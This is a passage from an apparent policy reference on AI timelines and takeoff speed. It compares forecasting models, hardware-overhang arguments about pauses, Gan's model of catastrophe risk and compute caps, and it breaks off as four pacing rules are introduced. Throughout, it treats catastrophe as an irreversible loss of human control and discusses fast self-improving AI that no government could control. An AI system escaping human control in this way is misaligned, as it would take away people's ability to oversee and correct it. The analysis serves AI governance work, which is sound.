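Davidson's growth assumptions turned out to be too slow. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence around 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's model also tracks the world's largest training run, whoever carries it out, so it can't show how close the other developers are.

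### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built on Davidson's approach but changed the method for estimating when AI will be good enough. Davidson relied partly on comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 instead extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of coding task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, passing superintelligence on the way if progress doesn't stall first.

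The research depends throughout on labor, from people and increasingly from AI, and on compute for running experiments. Automating coding helps less and less as researchers run short of experiment compute. A rule that makes companies use more of their chips to serve customers could therefore slow research without reducing how many chips anyone owns.

The group's previous takeoff model couldn't have shown such effects properly. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. They assumed that training compute wouldn't grow during takeoff, so a freeze on training compute would have had no effect in their model.

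The AI Futures Project had used a separate model to forecast when AI would fully automate coding. Replacing it made the estimated date three to five years later. In the comparison that gives five years, about one year came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and another from counting experiment compute as an input. Policies can also change compute, staff and experiments, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how sensitive timelines are to these inputs.

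How much a compute policy could slow takeoff depends on whether AI can keep accelerating by improving its research taste alone. In 38% of the group's simulations with Eli Lifland's estimates, it can, with each doubling of AI's contribution to research taking less time than the last, even without extra compute. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so a fast takeoff also requires more compute or better coding. Limiting compute growth has more effect on takeoff when better research taste alone can't sustain the acceleration.

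The AI Futures Project revised the model again in 2026. The model had used time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, but people disagreed about how long a horizon it would need. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates.

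Two other changes matter more for screening policies. The model now simulates the leading developer's training runs, because software improvements don't help until someone trains a system that uses them. This lowers the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs and lets analysts test policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. The group also decided to assume in its forecasts that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. Under the new assumption, analysts can add a policy to the forecast without counting part of its effect twice.

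### One lever, several axes

Suppose AI is two orders of magnitude of effective compute away from the start of takeoff, and takeoff itself requires another three. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, takeoff starts in two years and lasts three. A policy that permanently halves this rate makes the wait four years and the takeoff six. An analyst of this policy can't assume the longer wait without the longer takeoff, because both follow from the same growth rate. If governments lifted the policy just as takeoff began, the wait would still be four years but takeoff would last three, assuming growth immediately returned to its old rate.

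The causes also affect each other. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has only eight parameters, which makes this easy to see. METR is an organization that evaluates AI systems. In its model, software improves at the rate

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human research labor, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated, C is compute and S is software efficiency. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute, while β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. Automation matters because people can concentrate on whatever AI can't do: if AI takes over half the tasks, there is twice as much human labor for each of the rest.

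A cut in compute slows progress in three ways. It shrinks the effective compute behind the best AI, which is C × S. It leaves less compute for research. It also makes AI weaker, so AI automates fewer tasks and people have to spread their work over more of them. With exponents in the middle of METR's ranges, halving compute would immediately slow software progress by about 38%, before counting the loss of automation. METR's model doesn't cover what happens after AI overtakes the best researchers, so it is better for estimating the effect on timelines than the effect on takeoff.

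*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar warning. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, which wouldn't happen if software kept improving at its old pace. The paper puts that pace at about 3.5-fold a year, so an analyst who slows compute growth but leaves software progress unchanged could miss much of the effect. The two growth rates would not fall in strict proportion, however, if AI could keep accelerating through better software alone.

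Polarity is part of the same system. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development: writing better software, designing better chips, and, with robots, building more chip factories. Training a new system takes about three months, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a factory takes years. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, and about 90% for all three together.

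Who gains power also depends on which loops drive takeoff. Forethought expects a takeoff driven by software alone to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among those who own the chips and algorithms. If takeoff needs all three loops, industrial capacity matters more, and countries such as China and the Gulf states may play a larger part. A US rule limiting the use of AI in software research might therefore slow takeoff and also increase the number of leading countries. An analyst who recorded only the slower takeoff would misclassify any effect on polarity.

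Takeoff speed also changes how much advantage a lead gives. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. In a slower takeoff, the same six months might give it only a modest advantage. A slower takeoff may therefore make the world less unipolar in practice even if the lead does not shrink.

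Forecasters disagree about how timelines relate to takeoff speed. Cotra thinks people who expect slower takeoff probably expect longer timelines too, and in the AI Futures Project's simulations, short timelines tend to come with fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model behind them, isn't sure this pattern is right, because after a long wait there would be vast amounts of compute ready to use. Davidson found that the relationship depends on what varies. If advanced AI is easier to build, it tends to arrive sooner and takeoff is faster. But if the difficulty stays the same and the gap between AI that can help with research and advanced AI is wider, takeoff is slower and advanced AI arrives earlier, because the AI that can help with research appears sooner.

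Analysts shouldn't infer a policy's effects from these patterns, because delaying AI doesn't make it harder to build. They have to trace what the policy itself would cause, taking into account when it applies. For example, the AI Futures Project expects early pacing to lengthen timelines more than takeoff.

### When an analyst can leave the axes fixed

There is a reasonable case for skipping this step. Most people who commission a screen don't lead a superpower's government, and their effect on when advanced AI arrives is tiny. Estimating that effect takes time and may make the result worse.

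This is clearly right for the finance ministry's income tax. But even a tiny effect on the axes can reverse a ranking if the policy's direct benefit is also tiny.

Suppose a research grant directly raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.01 percentage points, whether takeoff is slow or fast. Some of the results also help developers build more capable AI, which raises the chance of fast takeoff by 0.05 points. If a safe outcome is 40 points less likely under fast takeoff, this second effect lowers the chance of a safe outcome by 0.02 points, twice as much as the research raises it directly. Both effects are too small for anyone to notice, but the grant still does more harm than good. This could be a common problem, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities.

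The objection about guesswork is harder to answer. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the values in its model and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR points out that one of the model's 33 parameters, which sets whether each doubling of AI's time horizon comes more easily than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters also change their minds. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. That revision is at least as large as the delay the group thinks the United States could achieve alone.

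However, a policy's effect can be easier to estimate than the arrival date. An analyst can run a model with and without the policy, using the same parameters, and compare the results. Suppose that without the policy, the Automated Coder arrives in 2028 under one set of parameters and in 2049 under another, and that the policy delays it by one year in the first case and three in the second. The arrival dates are 21 years apart, but the estimated delays differ by only two years. This comparison doesn't help if the model leaves out the way the policy works. For example, an analyst can't use a model with fixed training compute to estimate the effect of a freeze.

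An analyst who leaves an axis fixed is estimating that the policy's average effect on it is zero. That may be the best available estimate if the analyst has no idea which way the policy would push. It can't be right for a pause that works, since the immediate effect of such a pause is to delay advanced AI. METR allows for this in its own forecast. It thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

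Treating an axis as fixed can mislead even small actors when many of them face the same choice. Each lab may correctly conclude that stopping alone wouldn't delay advanced AI for long, and so keep going, even though the delay could be much longer if they all stopped together. Employees of these companies seem to see the problem. The think tank IFP reports that over 1,300 of them called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. An analyst advising a single lab should therefore screen two policies: stopping alone, with timelines treated as nearly fixed, and joining an agreement to stop, with timelines treated as something the agreement can change.

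## Pauses and takeoff speed: the hardware overhang argument

If labs agreed to pause together, they would lengthen timelines, but they might also speed up takeoff once the pause ended, because chips would have kept improving and labs could suddenly train much larger models. The compute left unused during the pause is called a hardware overhang, and some people conclude from it that a pause would make AI more dangerous.

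### What "overhang" means

The term "hardware overhang" is older than the debate about pauses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed hardware overhangs in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a reason why AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. *Hardware overhang*, a short entry by the forecasting group AI Impacts, defines this kind of overhang as a situation in which, by the time someone develops the software for a powerful AI, there is already enough hardware to run many such systems. As soon as one exists, there are therefore probably a great many. If the software came first, while the hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a while. This kind of overhang doesn't require a pause. A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, doubted that it would matter much, because people had probably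 used up the spare hardware already and could only do so once.

In the debate about pauses, "overhang" usually refers to training. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman says there is an overhang to the extent that leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed, especially by using more training compute. If a rule limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations and labs could otherwise manage 10²⁸, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

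Other writers use "overhang" to refer to software. Researchers might find better algorithms during a pause but not be allowed to use them in a large training run. There may also be large improvements that nobody has found yet but a capable AI would find quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think there is a lot of room for such improvements. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the book's website, points out that a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb.

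A pause on large training runs increases the compute available for training and for running copies of a finished system. It increases the number of untried algorithms only if researchers keep working on them. Undiscovered improvements would exist with or without a pause, so although they can make takeoff fast, they are not a reason against pausing.

### Altman's two-by-two matrix

In a 2023 post, reprinted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive considered the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought "the safest quadrant" was short timelines with slow takeoff. Shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and to make slow takeoff more likely by reducing the compute overhang. Slow takeoff would give people more time to solve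 the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

Altman at least allowed one axis to depend on the other, which an analyst with fixed axes can't do. But his ranking of the quadrants is odd, because a world with long timelines and slow takeoff would have just as much time during takeoff and more time before it. It should be at least as safe unless the delay brings some other trouble, such as more competitors. A better argument is that developers can't count on getting both long timelines and a slow takeoff, because waiting makes takeoff faster. Even then, hurrying helps only if the time gained during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it. If hurrying starts takeoff twelve months earlier and makes it four months longer, a month during takeoff has to be worth more than three months before it.

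It is also unclear which overhang Altman meant. If AGI arrived soon, labs would probably still be able to scale up training, so the training overhang could be large. His claim is easier to defend if he meant the compute available to run copies of an AI, since the world would have fewer chips for this if powerful AI arrived early.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum suspected that Altman was rationalizing what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. The commenter granted that short timelines might be good for coordination, but only if developers were trying to coordinate, and said that releasing ChatGPT seemed to have shortened timelines and made the race worse. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Altman later rushed to build far more computing hardware. This weakens the case for expecting OpenAI's haste to reduce the overhang, at least in Bostrom's sense, because more chips mean more copies of whatever system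 comes first. The overhang argument could still be right whatever OpenAI does.

In the original post, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman says that coordinating to slow down at critical junctures will probably be important, and that the most advanced developers may at some point need to limit the growth of training compute.

### What the argument has to assume

Critics of a pause need four premises to show that it would do more harm than good. Chips have to keep improving and piling up during the pause. The pause has to end fairly suddenly. Developers have to be able to turn the extra compute into capability quickly. The faster progress has to be dangerous enough to outweigh whatever good the pause did.

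The invented pause from earlier in this reference shows how much the overhang argument requires. That pause was the worse policy only if it raised the chance of fast takeoff from 50% to above 75%. Suppose it turns a slow takeoff into a fast one only when chips pile up, the pause ends suddenly and developers catch up quickly. If each of these is 70% likely and they are independent, all three happen about a third of the time. The chance of fast takeoff then rises to 67%, and the pause is still the better policy by about three points. At 80% each, the chance rises to 76% and the pause becomes the slightly worse one.

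The premises aren't independent. For example, a long pause gives chips more time to accumulate, but it also gives investors and researchers more time to leave the field.

### The supply of chips

Chipmakers plan new designs and factories partly around what they expect AI developers to buy. If governments stopped developers from training larger models, some of that demand would disappear. Companies would invest less in new chips, factories and data centers, and fewer people might enter the field. Jeffrey Heninger makes this point in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, noting that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, another type of AI chip.

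The usual reply is that chips have other buyers. Gamers bought graphics processors long before AI labs did. More importantly, companies need chips to run the models they already have, and their customers could keep finding new uses for those models throughout a pause. An interview summary by Reed calls this a "product overhang", meaning that people are so far from fully adopting current models that they could spend years learning to use them better. A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied to Heninger that AI may be unlike most technologies because its bottleneck could be compute, which will get cheaper whether or not frontier development pauses.

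Both sides can be right about different pauses. If companies can still sell access to existing models, the stock of chips will probably keep growing, though more slowly than it would have without the pause. If governments also restrict chip production, or investors lose interest in AI altogether, much less compute will be available when the pause ends.

### How the pause ends

An overhang has no effect while the restriction holds. Stein-Perlman therefore asks whether labs can evade a limit on training compute and whether the limit could end suddenly. It might expire without being renewed, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it in a panic about progress abroad. How easily labs can evade the limit depends partly on where it is set. Inspectors can monitor all training runs above 10²⁶ operations much more easily than all runs above 10²⁰, but any threshold gets harder to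 monitor as the world's total compute grows.

Heninger thinks temporary bans rarely end suddenly. When a ban is about to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and now has the status quo on its side, while the industry that opposed it has probably lost money and influence. When bans do end, other rules often replace them. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA. Strict guidelines replaced it after the Asilomar conference the following year. Some of these have since been relaxed, but the field is still more heavily regulated than it was before the ban.

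That is decent evidence about domestic regulation, but it is less useful for an agreement between rival states, which could collapse in a day if one caught the other cheating. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that such a moratorium could let compute accumulate, or leave many developers just below the threshold and ready to race when it lifts, according to the summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. In the second case, the pause would have changed the number of leading developers as well as takeoff speed.

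Stein-Perlman advises planning what comes after a limit before imposing it. A limit that rises gradually, or is replaced by safety audits of large training runs, leaves less room for a jump than one that just ends.

### Catching up

Suppose labs stop scaling up for two years and then start again. In one simple model, they quickly reach the level they would have reached without the pause. In another, they resume where they left off and progress at the old rate, so they stay two years behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the actual result would fall between the two but doesn't know where. How much labs can catch up also matters for polarity, since a leading lab that can catch up after a pause doesn't lose its whole lead by pausing.

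He suggests imagining that a lab had done a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018, and asking how much worse the result would have been than GPT-4. If it would have been much worse, developers need more than compute. They also need the methods and experience that come from years of building smaller systems. A lab probably does better with a run of 10²⁸ operations if it did one of 10²⁷ the year before.

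Labs that pause also lose feedback loops that usually speed them up. More capable AI helps with research and brings in revenue, and the prospect of further progress attracts investors and talented staff. Losing these benefits makes labs less likely to catch up fully after the pause. They lose less if the pause applies only to the largest training runs, because they can still test new algorithms on smaller models and earn money from the ones they already sell.

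### Precedents in other technologies

Heninger looked for cases where a technology had stopped improving for outside reasons, such as a war or a ban, while an important input kept getting better. If overhang were common, progress after such a stop should be unusually fast until the technology returned to its old trend.

Heninger searched two data collections. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time, and AI Impacts' own study of sudden technological progress has 21 case studies. He looked at several hundred graphs in all. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

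The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers had been able to get them since the late 1950s. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but it didn't quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. Few people were spending serious money on the record, so perhaps nobody was in a hurry to put a jet engine in a car.

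Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but their progress stalled for a technical reason. The next generation needed three changes at once, while most earlier transitions had needed one. Particle accelerators also went through slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. We can't learn from either case what happens when a government stops a technology that could have kept improving.

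Alcohol was a more direct test, since the United States banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. He also notes that advocates of nuclear power hope deregulation would cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. If they believed in a full overhang, they would extend the falling cost trend of the 1960s to the present and expect a millionfold fall.

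Heninger concluded that technologies don't typically develop an overhang after an outside interruption, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if it resumed at all. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a commenter offered the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. Countries built few new battleships under the treaties, while aircraft kept improving. American carrier strength then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, by the commenter's count, which treats a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one. Heninger found that the available data on naval tonnage were wrong by a factor of ten in places. The data seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. Another commenter pointed out that the Americans built so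 many carriers because they were at war.

The study is good evidence against assuming an overhang by default. It is weaker evidence about a long pause on AI training, because the sample contains very few outside interruptions and none in a technology that depends as heavily as AI does on one rapidly improving input. Progress did speed up in the case of the land speed record, where a much better engine was already available.

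### Whether faster progress is worse

Critics of a pause usually assume that steady progress would be safer than a delay followed by a jump. Stein-Perlman finds this plausible because, like the AI Futures Project, he thinks safety researchers gain most from extra time when dangerous AI is close. With steady progress, governments and auditors would also have longer to adjust to each new level of capability.

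Yudkowsky and Soares reject the assumption that hurrying would produce steady progress. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. Chimpanzee-level intelligence developed into human-level intelligence gradually, but still far too quickly for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large fraction of the world's compute might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that allowed a thousand smarter successors to run. And if training takes much more compute than running the finished system, the end of training frees enough hardware to run many copies. Takeoff would then be fast with or without a pause, and hurrying would only leave less time before it.

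They also doubt that building more AIs sooner, or more capable ones, would solve the alignment problem. Developers grow AIs rather than designing them, and nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about takeoff, the pause would not be what makes it fast. The overhang argument applies only if takeoff would be slow without a pause and fast with one, so an analyst who thinks this is unlikely should give the argument little weight.

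### Other ways a pause can backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen dangers of pauses and of campaigns for them, including an overhang. Bostrom considers timing from the perspective of people alive now, many of whom will die of disease and old age unless superintelligence arrives in time to cure them. He therefore prefers fairly short delays, but most of the dangers he lists don't depend on that perspective.

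A pause could change who leads AI development. Development might move to less scrupulous companies, to less cooperative states, or to the military if the pause exempted national security. States that had signed an agreement could continue in secret. The campaign for a pause could also draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the race.

If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A short moratorium could also harden into a permanent ban. The overhang Bostrom describes includes both hardware and algorithms. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and no government could then control it.

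Bostrom's list of outcomes helps an analyst find ones missing from a grid, such as a pause that holds for civilian companies while military programs continue. The list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good, because Bostrom gives no probabilities for the outcomes.

He also compares pauses by who imposes them. A frontrunner can use some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, although current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to outlast its purpose or push work into the military. An international prohibition with good verification could avoid some of those problems, but it might become permanent because development could not continue anywhere.

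Bostrom doesn't say which kind of pause would leave the largest overhang, but a pause by the frontrunner alone should leave the smallest, because competitors would keep using new compute as it arrives. The most capable AI in the world would then stay close to what the available chips allow.

### A pause in Gan's model

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) offers a way to quantify the argument. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models takeoff from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model takes its 18-month takeoff, and the 75% chance of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control) that goes with it, from the AI Futures Project. Gan says the results show what such judgments imply and are not estimates.

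Capability F runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and it grows at the rate

φ(F) × (x × K)^½

where K is the lab's total compute, x is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of capability F. The lab's research compute is x × K. Because of the exponent of one half, a lab needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast. Compute doubles every six months whatever the policy, so Gan builds in the premise that chips keep piling up.

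At full speed, the lab uses half its compute for capability research. After a year's pause it has four times as much compute, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the old one. Since compute keeps growing at the same rate, the lab can make the same progress a year later while using only an eighth of its compute for capability research. Takeoff still lasts 18 months, and the lab can use the rest of its compute for safety research or to serve customers.

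If the lab goes back to spending half, it restarts at twice its old speed. This speedup shrinks as the lab catches up, but the lab finishes takeoff about 11 months after restarting. A twelve-month pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months.

The same equation gives the length of takeoff after other pauses. If compute grows by a factor of m during a pause just before takeoff, and the lab then returns to its usual share while compute doubles every six months, takeoff lasts

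12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / √m) months

| Pause just before takeoff | Growth in compute during the pause | Length of takeoff afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 months |
| 3 months | 1.4-fold | 16.1 months |
| 1 year | None | 18 months |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 14.4 months |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 16-fold | 6.5 months |

These figures probably overstate the effect for a given amount of compute, because the lab in the model can use its new chips at full efficiency from the first day. But they leave out any algorithms that researchers discover during the pause.

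### Danger per month and danger per step

A shorter takeoff is not necessarily more dangerous. Gan separates two sources of danger. The first is having an AI of a given capability in the world, which adds danger every month that people use it. The second is training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet, which adds danger with every step in capability. Gan compares the first to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and the second to the danger of each stretch climbed.

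The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where h is the danger per month, k is the danger per step, speed is how fast capability is growing, and S is the safety knowledge researchers have built up. At twice the speed, the k term is twice as large each month, but the lab needs only half as many months to cover the same ground. The danger per step therefore adds up to the same total at any speed. The danger per month adds up to less, because the lab spends less time at each level. If safety research achieves nothing, a lab that catches up quickly after a pause is therefore safer during the catch-up than one that goes at the original pace.

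Gan calculates the effect of a twelve-month pause, assuming that safety research yields no knowledge. A pause at the very start of takeoff adds 0.028 to the total danger because people spend another year with a fairly weak AI, but the faster progress afterward removes 0.201. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

Faster progress avoids about as much risk whenever the pause begins, but waiting adds more risk as the AI becomes more capable. If only these two effects are counted, a pause that begins 12.8 months into takeoff leaves the risk unchanged, and a later one raises it. But if safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, and the lab returns to its original path afterward, a short pause still lowers the risk until about month 16.

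Gan's result runs against the usual overhang argument because Gan assumes that the monthly danger from advancing rises in proportion to speed. In Gan's scenario, half the danger over a stretch of takeoff at the original pace comes from time and half from advancing. A lab that goes twice as fast halves the part that comes from time. If the monthly danger from advancing doubles, as Gan assumes, the total danger falls by a quarter. If it triples, the total stays the same, and if it quadruples, the total rises by a quarter.

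People who worry about overhang presumably expect something like the last case. Developers who rush from one model to the next have less time to test each one and may miss warning signs. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, but nobody has measured how fast it rises.

Faster progress also raises risk when safety research works, because it leaves researchers fewer months to build up knowledge. In one version of the scenario, the lab moves its research compute into safety for the first year and then repeats its original path at the original pace, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. In another, a similar pause starts at month 1.5 and the lab then catches up by going back to its full research share, which leaves a 20% chance. The pause keeps most of its benefit even when the lab catches up, but a slower return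 is safer.

Gan and Bostrom also differ on when to pause. Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with safety. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is the start of takeoff, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. The best time moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies by the end. In that case, pausing at month 9.2 leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the start.

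### Which pauses speed up takeoff

A pause is most likely to speed up takeoff if it lasts for years, comes before takeoff begins, restricts training but not chips, and ends abruptly with no limit on what developers do next. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff if it ended with a lot of compute unused, a danger its own *AI 2040* plan must address. The temptation to break such an agreement may also grow over time. In Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a mutual pause but only 5.7 months after both sides had kept to it for two years.

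A pause has little effect on takeoff speed if it lasts only a few months or if it stops the growth of compute as well as training. Even a long pause need not speed up takeoff if developers have to limit their research compute when they restart. In Gan's model, two labs that each pause for a year have the same overhang, but takeoff lasts 11 months for the lab that restarts with half its compute and 18 months for the lab that restarts with an eighth. Caps on compute can therefore be part of ending a pause as well as an alternative to pausing.

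For a pause close to the start of takeoff, the answer also depends on whether the pause counts as part of takeoff. A one-year pause just before the Automated Coder shortens takeoff from 18 months to 11, while the same pause just after it lengthens takeoff to 23 months, because that total includes the pause. Developers do almost exactly the same things in both cases, but an analyst with a single column for takeoff speed would score the first as faster and the second as slower. Recording the length of the pause separately from the speed of progress afterward avoids this. The analyst should also screen a pause that ends abruptly separately from one that ends with limits on research compute, since the two can lead to different cells.

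## Compute caps and pacing rules: effects on timelines and takeoff length

A compute cap, unlike a pause, lets developers keep training new models, but with less compute than they would like, so AI improves more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends largely on whether the cap also slows software progress.

Suppose a government caps training runs at one hundredth of the compute needed to train a dangerous system with today's methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that better software cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, developers could train the dangerous system within the cap after a little over four years. If the cap also halved the pace of software progress, it would take more than eight years.

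### Counting the innovations that fit under a cap

Barnett studied Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had published unusually full accounts of their training. He listed 36 innovations the developers had used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each one, he found the original research paper, added up the operations used in its experiments and worked out how fast the researchers' chips were.

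Some important innovations took very little computation. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100, a more recent Nvidia chip. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, in several cases because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Innovations that took few operations could still require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

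Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under various compute caps. Limiting them to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting them to eight H100 GPUs. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically.

Losing half the innovations wouldn't necessarily mean losing half the progress, because the count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor refinement. The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. Researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments or run their chips for longer, so more innovations might survive than Barnett counted. But fewer might survive if the experiments took more compute than the papers report, since published papers leave out failed experiments and many leave out the larger tests that show whether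 an idea still works at scale. The study also excludes closed models and everything developers do after pretraining.

The compute used for each innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost no operations. If that continued to 2028, the median would be about 10²⁴ operations, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow software progress, even though they are a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. But researchers may have used more compute partly because they had more of it, so the trend may overstate how much they need.

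### Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* starts from the other end, with the growth of compute and the length of task that AI can complete. Both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper links them in a model where capability depends on training compute and software, and software improves only as fast as developers can run experiments:

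growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + δ × growth in experiment compute)

Here γ is how much a time horizon grows when effective compute grows, and δ is how much software improves when experiment compute grows.

The forecast takes its compute figures from OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumes that growth after 2030 stays at the 2029–2030 rate. In the forecast, this slowdown delays AI that can do month-long software tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. It delays 80% reliability on the same tasks by seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress they require comes after compute growth has slowed.

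As a check, the paper compares large and small models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same software. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. But the check covers only two families, and the gains seemed to level off somewhat among the largest models. If this leveling off is real, the delay to week-long tasks would be seven years instead of two.

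The dates are already outdated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If that is right, slower compute growth from 2028 would hardly delay month-long tasks, because AI would be able to do them at about the time the slowdown began, but it would delay later advances. The same slowdown could therefore lengthen timelines if they were already long, but lengthen takeoff if they were short.

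### How far apart the two studies are

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett asks how a cap would affect software, while the time-horizon forecast covers finished systems, which also need compute for training. A cap would therefore delay those systems even if it had no effect on software.

The forecasting paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for δ at OpenAI. At that value, training compute accounts for just over half the growth in time horizons, and software accounts for the rest. Halving compute growth would halve the growth in time horizons if software progress slowed in proportion, but would cut it by only about 26% if software progress continued at its old pace. The cut is about 45% in another version of the paper's model, where research staff also contribute to software. So a policy that halves compute growth would probably slow the growth in time horizons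 by between a quarter and a half.

The size of the experiments researchers need determines whether the answer is nearer a quarter or a half. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in a frontier model, so they might need bigger ones as models grow. But they can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and they might get better at it with more work.

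Neither study is much help with takeoff. The innovations Barnett studied come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and the forecasting paper explicitly rules out AI progress continuing to accelerate through software alone. Chan and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that it could. If those estimates held after AI had fully automated AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. In that case, a compute cap might delay the Automated Coder by years and still be followed by a fast takeoff.

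### Four rules for pacing

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules for US companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. A government could adopt them roughly in order, starting with the easiest, though the group recommends choosing only one of the second and third.

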